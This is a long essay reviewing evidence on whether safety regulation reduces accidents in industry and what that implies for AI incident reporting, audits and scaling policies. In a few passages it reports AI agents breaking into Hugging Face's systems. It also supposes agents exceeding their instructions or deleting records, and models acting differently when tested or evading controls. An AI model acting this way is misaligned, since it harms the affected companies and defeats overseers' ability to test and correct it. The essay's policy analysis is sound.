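A fall of 3% to 10% may seem too small to square with the claim that regulation has made an industry many times safer. But it is the effect of one more inspection where there is already a law, an inspectorate and a threat of fines. If every added measure cut accidents by the Californian 9.4%, the number needed for a tenfold fall would be

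n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.906) ≈ 23.

A tenfold effect would take 13 measures at one end of the Californian interval and 114 at the other. A mature industry has far more than 23 safety rules, so an effect that large is arithmetically possible, but it hasn't been shown, because the 23rd measure may not work as well as the first.

Suppose that each measure reduces the logarithm of the accident rate by 90% as much as the one before it. If the 9.4% cut came from the first measure, adding more measures could never bring the total reduction above 63%. If it came from the tenth, the first measure cut accidents by 22% and the ten together cut them by 81%. The estimate is consistent with both cases, so a modest effect from one added measure doesn't show whether the total effect is large.

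Estimates at the margin can also be too high. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which companies caught breaking safety rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Adding up the improvements at inspected sites would then overstate the benefit to the country.

Claims about the whole regime need an estimate of what would have happened without it. Schubert and colleagues repeat a claim by the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, that the law creating OSHA has saved more than 712,000 lives. But none of the 12 studies they pooled estimates the effect of the law as a whole, and they point out that automation and a shift to less hazardous industries also made work safer.

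### Countries, decades and modes of transport

Only comparisons across countries or long periods include places with very little regulation, which makes them useful for testing extreme claims. For example, a country with hardly any oversight and an ordinary accident rate would count against the idea that regulation makes an industry ten times safer. But these comparisons also reflect differences in wealth and equipment.

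In Germany, the rate of fatal workplace accidents per hour worked fell by 90% between 1970 and 2023, according to the figures in Schubert and colleagues' review. The state labour inspectorates cut their company inspections by 79% between 1991 and 2023, but Germany's accident insurers also inspect workplaces, and their visits fell by only 7%. It would be unsafe to conclude from these trends that inspections don't matter, just as it would be unsafe to credit a law with every improvement that follows it.

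Comparing modes of transport is no more reliable. In Waycaster and colleagues' figures, airlines had about 0.04 deaths per billion passenger miles and private cars had about 9. New regulations cost $31 million per airline death and $150,000 per car death. The airline figure is high largely because so few people died, so it doesn't show that the safer mode gets far more regulation. In total, the rules for cars cost $63 billion, ten times as much as those for airlines.

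### What recurs and where it breaks down

The most consistent finding is that inspections help when inspectors have the power to act on what they find. Injuries fell after visits by OSHA and its Californian counterpart, both of which can fine employers, and mines became safer after the 1969 law gave their inspectors more power. In *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) kept 43 of the 11,947 papers they found and graded how well the higher-quality studies agreed. They found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and some evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

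But inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, and those workplaces have the most to fix, so the fine may explain little of the difference. In coal mines and airlines, fines had no clear benefit, and the 1941 mine law seems to have saved lives even though inspectors could not compel anyone to comply. The effects of the strongest powers, prosecution and forced closure, remain almost unstudied, and Mischke and colleagues found no usable studies of either.

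Losing supervisors seems to be harmful. Thrifts took more risk when their supervisors resigned, and banks and reactors farther from their regulator's office had worse records. The medical devices that moved to Class I are the main exception, though the threat of lawsuits may have replaced pressure from the regulator.

Hurried reviews are also associated with later safety problems. Drugs approved just before a deadline had more warnings, and reactors with shorter licence reviews filed more event reports. Difficult cases could distort the two comparisons in opposite directions, making deadlines look more harmful than they are and long reviews look less useful than they are. The agreement between the two industries is therefore mildly encouraging, but neither study shows that hurried reviews caused the problems.

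The cases do not settle whether voluntary codes need outside backing to work. The usual explanation is that INPO worked because insurers and a regulator backed it, while Responsible Care had little backing. This is plausible, but INPO, the voluntary scheme with the best reputation, is also the one researchers have been least able to test, because its record has no comparison group. The studies of Responsible Care, with and without outside certification, covered too few accidents to answer the question. In the Ontario trial, firms offered voluntary consultations had 5% higher odds of injury than those left alone, with an interval from 8% lower to 20% higher, according to Dyreborg and colleagues.

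The content of a rule or code may matter as much as who enforces it. Dyreborg and colleagues compare two efforts to protect loggers in West Virginia. Companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had 73% lower odds of injury than the rest of the industry. A state initiative based on training and site visits had no measurable effect, although the estimate was very imprecise. The companies that bought the machines may have been better run anyway, but it is hard to attribute such a large effect entirely to management.

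### Publication bias

Journals and researchers may prefer statistically significant results, which would make published studies exaggerate the typical effect. Suppose an inspection really cuts injuries by 3%, and many teams study it as precisely as the Californian lottery did. A team would get a significant result only if it happened to find a fall of at least 7.5%. About one team in nine would do so, and if only those teams published, the average published fall would be about 9%.

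That is almost exactly what the Californian study found. This match is a good reason to take seriously the federal figure of 3%, which came from the planned analysis. It doesn't show that the Californian estimate is inflated, because the two lotteries covered different workplaces and may have had different effects.

The reviews provide little evidence about publication bias, because Schubert and colleagues did not test for it and Dyreborg and colleagues could not. An earlier review by Andersen and others, which supplied 10 of Schubert and colleagues' 12 studies, found no major sign of it for injuries. Researchers have also published many null results, including the early studies of OSHA, the reanalysis of reactor sales and the work on chemical certification. Whether regulation works is contested, so a finding of no effect can be as publishable as a positive one.

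The bias is probably worse where accidents are rare. A researcher who finds three crashes in one group of airlines and four in another has little to report and may never write it up. Some cells marked "none found" could therefore be cases where someone started a study and abandoned it.

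## Counting AI accidents and studying AI laws

No study seems to have credibly estimated how an AI law changed the rate of AI accidents, though one may exist. Two papers from 2026 come closest, one using news reports of incidents and the other posts on pornography forums. A better study would be hard to do now because most incident counts come from the news, AI companies rarely publish how much people use their systems, and the new laws apply to nearly every large developer at once. Studying the thousands of companies that use AI, rather than the few that build the largest models, would at least allow a proper comparison group.

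### The nearest thing to an estimate

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of incidents shortly before and after events that might have changed it. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, the researchers took monthly counts of incidents in the news and adjusted them for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software. They then compared the three months before each of 22 laws, policies and other events with the three months after. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, with p-values corrected for the number of tests.

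| Event | Change in adjusted incidents | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Texas deepfake law, September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's contest to detect deepfakes, December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake law, January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update, August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

None of the three laws had a significant effect. Abraham and colleagues conclude that TikTok's policy worked because a platform can control what its users post, whereas laws are hard to enforce against anonymous people who share free software. But only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month appeared in the news in 2020, so the six months around TikTok's policy probably contained one or two, too few to support any conclusion about the policy. The result for the EU AI Act is also uninformative, because companies did not yet have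 to comply with it when it entered into force.

The paper also tests 17 events in the history of automated vehicles, such as fatal crashes and new regulations, and finds no significant effect from any of them. The data include only 75 incidents over more than ten years, so an average six-month window has three or four, far too few to detect even a halving of the incident rate.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used a stronger design. They studied the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down. The researchers tracked deepfake posts on three other sites.

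Their method, called synthetic control, builds a comparison group from several imperfect ones. Each site has sections for other kinds of pornography, which the law should have affected much less. The researchers found the weighted average of those sections that best matched the deepfake section before the House vote, then used the same weights to predict what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown:

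estimated effect in a week = posts in the deepfake section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights are all zero or positive and add up to 1. Deepfake posts exceeded the prediction by 737 a week at one site. At a second site, posts labelled as AI-generated exceeded it by 103 a week, though two related categories showed no significant change. At the third site, 4chan, posts exceeded the prediction by 3,294 a week on a message board where most threads ask for deepfakes of particular people.

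These figures make it unlikely that the law and the shutdown together quickly reduced posting on these sites, but they don't show what the law did by itself. Users of MrDeepfakes needed another site after the shutdown. A British online safety law had a compliance deadline in March 2025, and posts at the first site began to exceed the prediction around then, before the House vote. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April. AI image tools were improving, which would have increased deepfake posts without affecting the other sections. The researchers found no sign that any of the sites was removing images, so the study measures how users reacted to the prospect of a law rather than its enforcement.

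Other work on AI laws and incidents doesn't estimate the laws' effect on incidents. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects more than 2,500 incidents a month by 2030 if AI spreads unchecked, and fewer than today under strong oversight. The projection assumes that oversight works, so it can't be evidence for that. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared the handling of 480 incidents with the requirements of the EU AI Act and two other frameworks. Compliance with the Act was 17 times higher where a company's own monitoring had detected the incident. The paper warns that companies with good monitoring may also differ from others in other ways. Its sample contains only incidents, so it cannot show whether compliance makes them rarer.

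### Incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database collects news reports, some submitted by the public, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger AI Incidents Monitor, which scans 150,000 news sources, according to Digital Watch's *OECD releases AI Incidents Monitor to address AI challenges with evidence-based policies*. The monitor counted 844 incidents and hazards in its busiest month in early 2024, more than two-thirds of the AI Incident Database's October 2025 total. Even so, incidents reported in the media are probably a small subset of all incidents, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*.

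People who maintain incident databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Six of the 12 concerned individual people and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the cases must have come from a few entries that describe many people at once, such as one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries grew sixfold in a year, while the number of cases grew at least five-thousandfold.

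News coverage depends on what editors find interesting. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, but a theme's share can fall while the number of incidents in it rises.

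### Incidents that the law makes companies report

Mandatory reports could be more consistent than news stories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting laws, which differ in whom they cover and what they count.

| | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, to the state's emergency office | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
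| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| European Union | Companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems; developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | For high-risk systems, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

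The same event can count under one definition but not another. If an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's records and a technician stops it in time, the AI Incident Database could list the event as a near miss. It would not be a serious incident under the EU Act, which requires actual harm. In California it would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

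None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The EU's reports go to different bodies, none of which has to combine the figures. The EU has also postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there will probably be few reports about those systems until then. And because the duty to report begins with the law, there are no earlier reports for comparison, so researchers can't use these reports to find out whether California's law, for example, reduced incidents.

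### How scrutiny raises the count

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that state laws may be poorly suited to such events, and that the EU's reporting duty also has important limits. It also mentions two incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light later, so a count made when the Hugging Face break-in became public would have missed both.

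After a widely reported incident, companies and journalists tend to look harder for others, and they may find older ones. If a new law takes effect at about the same time, it will seem to have caused a rise in incidents. Sorting incidents by when they happened rather than when they were reported solves only part of the problem, because recent incidents have had less time to be reported. Abraham and colleagues found that automated-vehicle incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. A study that ended six months after a law took effect would miss many of the incidents from that period and could wrongly credit the law with a fall in incidents.

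A law that improved monitoring inside companies would also raise the number of recorded incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, which suggests that the monitors still miss many.

### How much AI people use

Even a complete list of incidents would not give an accident rate without a measure of exposure. A recorded count combines three things:

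recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful incidents per unit of use × share recorded

If use triples, the share recorded doubles and each use becomes half as dangerous, recorded incidents still triple.

The right unit depends on the harm. Researchers might count dangerous chatbot advice per conversation about health, and wrongly refused loans per loan decision. They could count cases where an AI agent exceeds its instructions per agent-hour (an hour of work by one agent) at a given level of access to other systems, and cases where a model evades controls before release per training or test run. Developers hold the figures on conversations and training runs, while a bank that uses AI knows how many loan decisions the system makes. An agent's developer and the company that deploys it may each have only part of the record.

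Whether an accident rate rises or falls can depend on the unit of exposure, such as users or hours of use. Suppose a million people use AI agents for one hour a month each, and the agents cause 10 serious incidents a year. The next year the same people use them for five hours a month each, and there are 30 incidents. The rate per user has tripled, but the rate per agent-hour has fallen by 40%.

Mengesha and colleagues report that for most AI harms, figures on use do not exist or are not public. They suggest combining partial sources, such as surveys and census data, and asking experts for a plausible range if that fails. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate. They also prefer comparing trends rather than levels, because an error that stays constant over time cancels out. That helps with ordinary monitoring but not with evaluating a reporting law,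 because the law changes the share of harms recorded just as the comparison begins.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by counting bookmarks of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Recorded incidents reached their highest rate, 13.2 a month, in February to September 2025, but the risk adjusted for exposure was close to its long-run average because bookmarks had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use. Bookmarks show interest among programmers, but one person with one program can make thousands of images.

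### Automated vehicles

Automated vehicles have much better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report their total miles each year, with penalties for failing to do so. Abraham and colleagues used the collision reports to check the news-based count. The two barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for delays in the news raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. (The paper says that the overlap lasted 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74.)

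In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell to almost none, but the news-based count of incidents rose because of the publicity. A study using that count could have wrongly concluded that the suspension made the cars more dangerous.

The researchers used the mileage figures to calculate incidents per million miles, which declined from December 2020 to November 2024 while incidents per month stayed roughly flat. They take this to mean that the cars drove more without becoming more dangerous. But the decline could easily be chance (p = 0.27), and the calculation uses the news-based incidents, which they had just shown to be a poor guide. Dividing the state's collision reports by its mileage figures would be a better test.

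Good records can also become much less useful if the reporting rules change. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles in the United States since 2021, but in 2025 it narrowed which crashes they must report. The number of reports could fall after that change even if the number of crashes did not. A researcher who wants a consistent series across both periods has to count only the crashes that both versions of the requirement cover, which leaves fewer to study.

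A state's rules for automated vehicles mainly affect cars in that state, so cars elsewhere can serve as a comparison group unless the company responds by changing the software in its whole fleet. A comparison group is much harder to find for a chatbot that a company offers everywhere.

### New laws as natural experiments

Four changes in the law look at first like opportunities to measure an effect.

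| Change | Date | Possible comparison | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | Models just below the size threshold | Very few models near it |
| New York's frontier AI law | January 2027 | Developers it doesn't cover | The covered developers already follow California's similar law |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Systems whose duties start later | Few incident records from before |
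| Illinois's yearly outside audits | January 2028 | Developers it doesn't cover | Few developers, each serving every state |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A researcher could compare models just above and just below that line, as Johnson did with the cutoff for OSHA's press releases. But developers can choose to stay below the line, and few models will be close to it. The rules had also applied for a year before enforcement became possible in August 2026, so any effect from that date comes from possible enforcement and not from the rules themselves.

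New York's law adds little to California's. It often copies the Californian text directly (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and late amendments narrowed the remaining differences (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the differences as modest. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine them up to $3 million for repeated violations, compared with $1 million. California's law took effect a year earlier (KPMG), but comparing the two states over that year would reveal little about the law's effect, because a developer that improved its safety procedures for California in 2026 would have improved them for its users in New York too. A researcher could reasonably test whether the shorter deadline makes companies report faster,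 but that wouldn't show whether the law reduces accidents.

Illinois will require developers to have an outside audit every year, the first such rule in the United States according to Enterprise DNA. An audit is a substantial intervention, so it would be useful to compare a developer's incident record before and after its first one. But if the audit makes a model safer, it does so for users in every state, so users outside Illinois cannot serve as a comparison group. Developers too small for the law to cover would also be a poor comparison group, since their models can do less damage.

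The small number of developers is a problem even if one of them escapes a law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested their results by treating each unaffected section of a site as if it were the affected one, and checking how often it showed as large a change. With N sections in all, the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/N. On 4chan they had 10 sections, so the p-value could not be below 0.10. With six developers, one of them under a new law, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Reaching the usual 5% level would take at least 20 developers, however well the law worked.

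The EU's duties for high-risk systems are the most promising of the four. They will apply to many companies, and because they start on two dates, systems in the second group can serve as a comparison for those in the first. But that comparison lasts only eight months, and companies in the second group may already be preparing to comply. It also requires incident and usage data from both groups well before December 2027, and the law will not produce that data.

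### A lottery for audits

A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by choosing companies for audits at random. No regulator seems to have done this for AI. Suppose 2,000 banks, insurers and phone companies let AI agents change customers' accounts, and the regulator can audit only 1,000 of them in the first year. It picks those 1,000 at random, as California did with workplace inspections, and audits the others later. The auditors check what the agents can do without human approval, who reviews their logs and how quickly staff can stop them.

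The main outcome is the number of serious errors, such as a payment to the wrong person or a wrongly closed account. An audit will probably lead a company to discover more of its own errors, so the study should not rely on what companies report. It could instead count customer complaints upheld by an independent ombudsman, much as the Californian study of inspections used insurance claims. To check whether audits change how readily customers complain, reviewers could examine a random sample of the agents' actions at companies in both groups, without knowing which companies had been audited.

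Detecting a 20% fall in serious errors takes about 354 errors in the comparison group, or 708 if differences between companies double the variance. If companies average one serious error a year, 1,000 unaudited companies would be enough.

The study would need to count more errors if the regulator began auditing companies that had lost the draw. In OSHA's lottery, inspections of workplaces that had lost the draw helped narrow the difference in inspection rates between the two groups to 50 percentage points. With the same difference here, a true effect of 20% would appear as 10%, and the study would need nearly 3,000 errors in the comparison group. The regulator should therefore not audit the comparison group for the full year, except in an emergency.

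Many of the 2,000 companies will use the same few AI models, so their errors will be less independent than accidents at different factories. A faulty update could cause errors at 400 companies in one week. Choosing at random which of each supplier's customers to audit would divide the damage about evenly between the audited and unaudited groups. But if an auditor finds a fault and the supplier corrects it for everyone, the unaudited companies benefit too, and the study will understate what audits achieve. Randomly choosing suppliers instead of companies would avoid this, but there are too few suppliers. The study would therefore mostly measure the effect of changes that companies make to their own procedures.

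The regulator has to record several things before the draw:

- **The companies in the draw.** A full list, with the results, lets researchers identify the companies that lost, which was impossible in the Californian study.
- **What counts as an error.** Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If one fault misdirects 300 payments, the study needs a rule for whether to count 1 or 300.
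- **Use and past errors.** Each company should supply its agents' monthly actions and working hours, and the ombudsman its upheld complaints, for at least the previous year.
- **The systems.** Later changes in the model, its supplier or its permissions could otherwise look like effects of the audit.
- **The analysis.** A published plan should name the main outcome and the length of the study, so that nobody can choose the most flattering result afterwards.

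*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes another way to define incidents in advance. Each developer would write a detailed argument that its system is safe, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This would capture near misses, but a developer that made more claims would tend to have more incidents, so using one definition for all companies is better for comparing them.

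Audits might also lead companies to use their agents less. If audited companies have 15% fewer errors because their agents handle 15% fewer accounts, the agents are no safer per action. Customers may still benefit, but only if the employees who take over those accounts make fewer mistakes than the agents did.

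## How far the findings carry over to AI

Evidence from other industries somewhat supports inspecting companies that use AI and giving regulators enough skilled staff. It gives less support to approval before release or to voluntary codes. It cannot show how much strong regulation would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Informed guesses of that reduction range from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

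### A disagreement about tenfold effects

Both of those guesses come from the discussion of *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. In that post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that very good scaling policies might cut risk tenfold. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, called that "wild", partly because policies in general rarely achieve so much. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that national policies can have very large effects. He would not be surprised if nuclear regulation had cut nuclear harms at least tenfold compared with a very relaxed regime, or if drug regulation had done the same for side effects. He also gave worker protection as an example. Lifland withdrew his general argument, but raised his estimate of how much strong AI regulation would reduce risk only from a factor of about 1.15 to about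 1.25.

If the risk of catastrophe were 10%, cutting it by a factor of 10 would leave 1%, and cutting it by a factor of 1.25 would leave 8%. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue between Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, one of them called cutting the risk by a factor of 5 "pretty doable" but added that he didn't know.

Christiano's figure assumes very good implementation and international coordination, including export controls on countries that refuse to take part. Lifland had also forecast that a strong treaty would lower the risk from about 60% to 50%, a 1.2-fold cut. In March 2026 he added a note disowning that forecast without giving a new one, so he may no longer hold to his 1.25 figure either.

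Much of the disagreement is about how much of the risk a realistic policy could ever remove. Suppose that a share h of the risk comes from the possibility that advanced AI is simply too hard to make safe, and that policy cuts the rest by a factor of k. Then

remaining share of the risk = h + (1 − h)/k

If h, the share of risk that even a perfect policy would leave in place, is 0.8, the most that policy can achieve is a 1.25-fold cut. A tenfold cut requires h to be no more than 0.1. Lifland eventually guessed that a thousandfold increase in safety effort would remove about 20% of the risk, which is also a 1.25-fold cut. Christiano was sympathetic to the idea that more than a tenth of the risk lies in cases where developers would need quite different technology, but he thought good policies might force them to switch to it. Accident records from factories and airlines contain no information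 about h.

### The workplace figures

Finnveden took his figures for worker protection from Wikipedia. By these figures, the rate of fatal workplace accidents in the United States was about 17 times the Dutch rate, and India's was about 22 times the American rate. He did not claim to know the cause, but thought the gap between the Netherlands and the United States, both rich countries, showed that wealth could not explain all of the differences.

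The first ratio is roughly right. *International comparison of workplace fatal injury rate (3-year average)* gives 0.3 deaths per 100,000 workers for the Netherlands and 3.6 for the United States. The American rate is therefore 12 times the Dutch one, though with rounding the ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 15. The Indian ratio is more doubtful. At today's American rate, it would imply about 79 deaths per 100,000 workers in India. The highest rate in recent official figures is Malaysia's 14.6, though those figures omit many poor countries.

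Even an accurate ratio would not measure the effect of regulation. Our World in Data's *Fatal occupational injury rates* explains that the International Labour Organization's definition includes acts of violence, so a murder in an American shop counts. It also explains that each country's rate covers only the workers in its own records, so a country whose records omit small farms looks safer than it is. In the official figures, Sri Lanka, at 0.5, appears safer than Sweden. France is at 8.2 and Germany at 0.7, a gap as wide as the American–Dutch one, although EU safety directives apply in both countries.

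A country's overall death rate at work also depends on its mix of jobs. Suppose two countries both have death rates of 20 per 100,000 workers in dangerous industries and 0.5 in other industries. If dangerous industries employ 10% of workers in one country and 2% in the other, the overall rates are 2.45 and 0.89. The first country's rate is almost three times as high, even though each industry is equally safe in both.

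The United States and the Netherlands also both regulate workplaces, so comparing them shows the difference between two regimes rather than the effect of having regulation at all. For nuclear power and drugs, nobody seems to have estimated the effect of the whole regime. Finnveden could be right about all three, since a few dozen measures, each as effective as a Californian inspection, would together be enough for a tenfold cut. But his evidence doesn't establish this, and Lifland's figure of 1.25 has no better statistical basis.

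### What a transfer argument needs

Californian inspections reduced injuries through a fairly simple process. An inspector sees an unguarded saw and orders the employer to guard it, and fewer workers are hurt. A similar result for AI needs four things:

1. The mechanism is similar: harm comes from faults that a company can correct.
2. The incentives are similar: the company loses something if it leaves a fault alone.
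3. The regulator can detect the faults.
4. The harms are of the same kind. A measure that prevents many small errors may do nothing about a rare catastrophe.

The first three combine roughly as follows, ignoring the deterrent effect of a possible visit:

share of accidents prevented = share due to correctable faults × share of those faults detected × share of detected faults corrected

Multiplying invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for the three steps by which an inspection prevents accidents gives a 9% reduction, about the Californian figure. If inspectors of AI systems could detect only a tenth of the faults, rather than half, the reduction would be 1.8%. One weak step can therefore make the original estimate useless for AI, even if inspections still reduce accidents.

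OSHA's inspectors were adding to decades of regulation, while many AI systems have never had an outside inspection. The first inspections of AI systems might find more to correct, which would make the effect larger than in the American inspection lotteries.

The ratings in the table are judgements of how well each of four measures meets the conditions. The last column is included because a measure can fit AI well without having been shown to work anywhere.

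| Measure | Mechanism | Incentives | Detection | Harms | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting companies that use AI | Similar | Similar | Partly similar | Similar for everyday errors | 3% to 10% fewer injuries |
| Enough supervisory staff | Similar | Similar | Partly similar | Partly similar | Less risk-taking by thrifts |
| Approval before release | Partly similar | Similar | Weak | Partly similar | No estimate of its effect on safety |
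| Voluntary code with outside audit | Similar | Partly similar | Partly similar | Partly similar | No detectable effect on accidents |

### Inspectors and supervisors

The findings on inspection carry over best to companies that use AI for routine work. An agent that can move customers' money without human approval is a little like a saw without a guard. An inspector can find the fault by checking the agent's permissions, and the company can correct it the same day. Mistaken payments are frequent, limited in size and costly to the company, much like workplace injuries.

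The 3% to 10% estimate does not carry over to AI. A guard on a saw protects one workshop, while an AI developer's correction can reach every customer at once. A single inspection could therefore achieve far more, but a software update a week later could also undo the correction.

Inspectors could visit the developers of the most advanced models to check security, records and whether staff ran the tests they promised. Outsiders often cannot see these things. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* discusses a case in which Anthropic lowered a security requirement shortly before releasing a model. Greenblatt could not tell how many employees the new requirement covered or what had prompted the change. An inspector with a right of entry could probably find out in a day. Determining whether the model would help someone build a weapon is much harder, and an office inspection would not settle it.

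The evidence that regulators need adequate staff comes mainly from thrifts that took more risk after their supervisors resigned. Their owners kept the gains from risky loans, while deposit insurance covered much of the loss. AI developers may face a similar temptation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists reasons they may take too little care, including a race for market share and "judgment-proofness", meaning that a firm cannot pay for harm beyond the value of its assets.

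Suppose a firm worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and could halve that chance with a safety measure that costs $500 million. The measure would reduce expected damage by 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion, so it is worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose only $20 billion, so its expected gain is 0.5% of that, or $100 million, and an owner who cares only about profit will not pay for the measure. A supervisor can still require it, provided the supervisor knows about the measure and can judge whether the firm has carried it out.

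The comparison with banks is weaker here because AI supervisors have few settled methods, whereas bank examiners could read loan files using methods that many earlier examiners had tested. Filling the posts would therefore not be enough unless the people hired could evaluate AI systems.

### Approval before release

Proposals to license AI models are usually based on drug approval, but nobody seems to have measured how much safer approval made drugs. The finding that carries over best to AI is probably a modest one, that regulators should be wary of deadlines.

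A drug's chemistry also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can give an approved AI model new tools or train it further. Anyone else can do the same if the developer has published the model's parameters. Lifland raised this worry about openly released models, whose abilities may grow over time as others improve them.

Christiano argued that a standard does not have to classify every system correctly. It needs to flag more than 90% of those that really are unsafe. Lifland thought 90% too low, and pointed out that a higher standard would mean a longer pause. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models and developers never release one that fails, dangerous releases fall tenfold. But suppose a developer can alter a failed model slightly, without making it safer, and submit it once more. If the second result is independent of the first, the share that gets through is

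0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

and the cut is only about fivefold. The result is the same if developers get one attempt but a tenth of dangerous models come from countries outside the system. With both gaps, 27% get through, and the cut is less than fourfold. Christiano's tenfold figure therefore depends heavily on the international coordination he assumed.

### Voluntary codes with outside audit

METR, which tests AI models and consulted on the first scaling policies, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it expected widespread adoption of good scaling policies to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Christiano agreed that they would be, because some developers would not join and few would have adequate oversight.

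In *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano praised the concrete thresholds in Anthropic's policy but observed that the company could change the policy by publishing a new version with its board's approval. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a policy constrains developers least when competition is most intense, which is also when they have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

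An outside auditor could at least report whether a company keeps its promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On that description, the accord resembles Responsible Care with outside certification. Researchers had too few accidents to tell whether that arrangement helped, so the precedent is little evidence for or against the accord.

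INPO is the more hopeful precedent, because insurers and a regulator could act on its findings. Trout asks whether insurers could play a similar role in AI. Insurance tends to make a company less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers can offset this problem, called moral hazard, by charging riskier companies more, monitoring them or refusing to cover them. They reduce harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

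Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects insurance to work best when a few large developers insure against catastrophes with a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He doesn't expect this to happen without a legal mandate, which should also stop developers from setting up their own captive insurers. He combines economic theory with case studies, including cases where insurers underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He identifies conditions under which insurance might help but does not estimate its effect on accident rates.

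### Where AI differs

There are so few leading AI developers that a regulator could station staff at every one, which it could not do at every factory. But with so few firms, statistics would not show whether the staff reduced accidents.

Results that depend on a fixed checklist carry over less well to AI because the technology changes often. A rule about boiler pressure can stay useful for decades, but a rule written for chatbots may miss the main danger of an agent that runs for days with access to other systems. Findings about incentives should last longer, because a firm that profits from risk while others bear the losses needs oversight whatever it makes.

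Misuse by third parties limits what regulating AI developers can achieve. Employers control most of the conditions in which their workers get hurt. An AI developer can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it has little control over someone who runs its published model on their own computer.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Employers have similarly corrected faults just long enough to satisfy an inspector, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. People intended those deceptions, so investigators could look for a motive, a document or a line of code. A model can acquire the tendency in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably detect it by examining the model's parameters.

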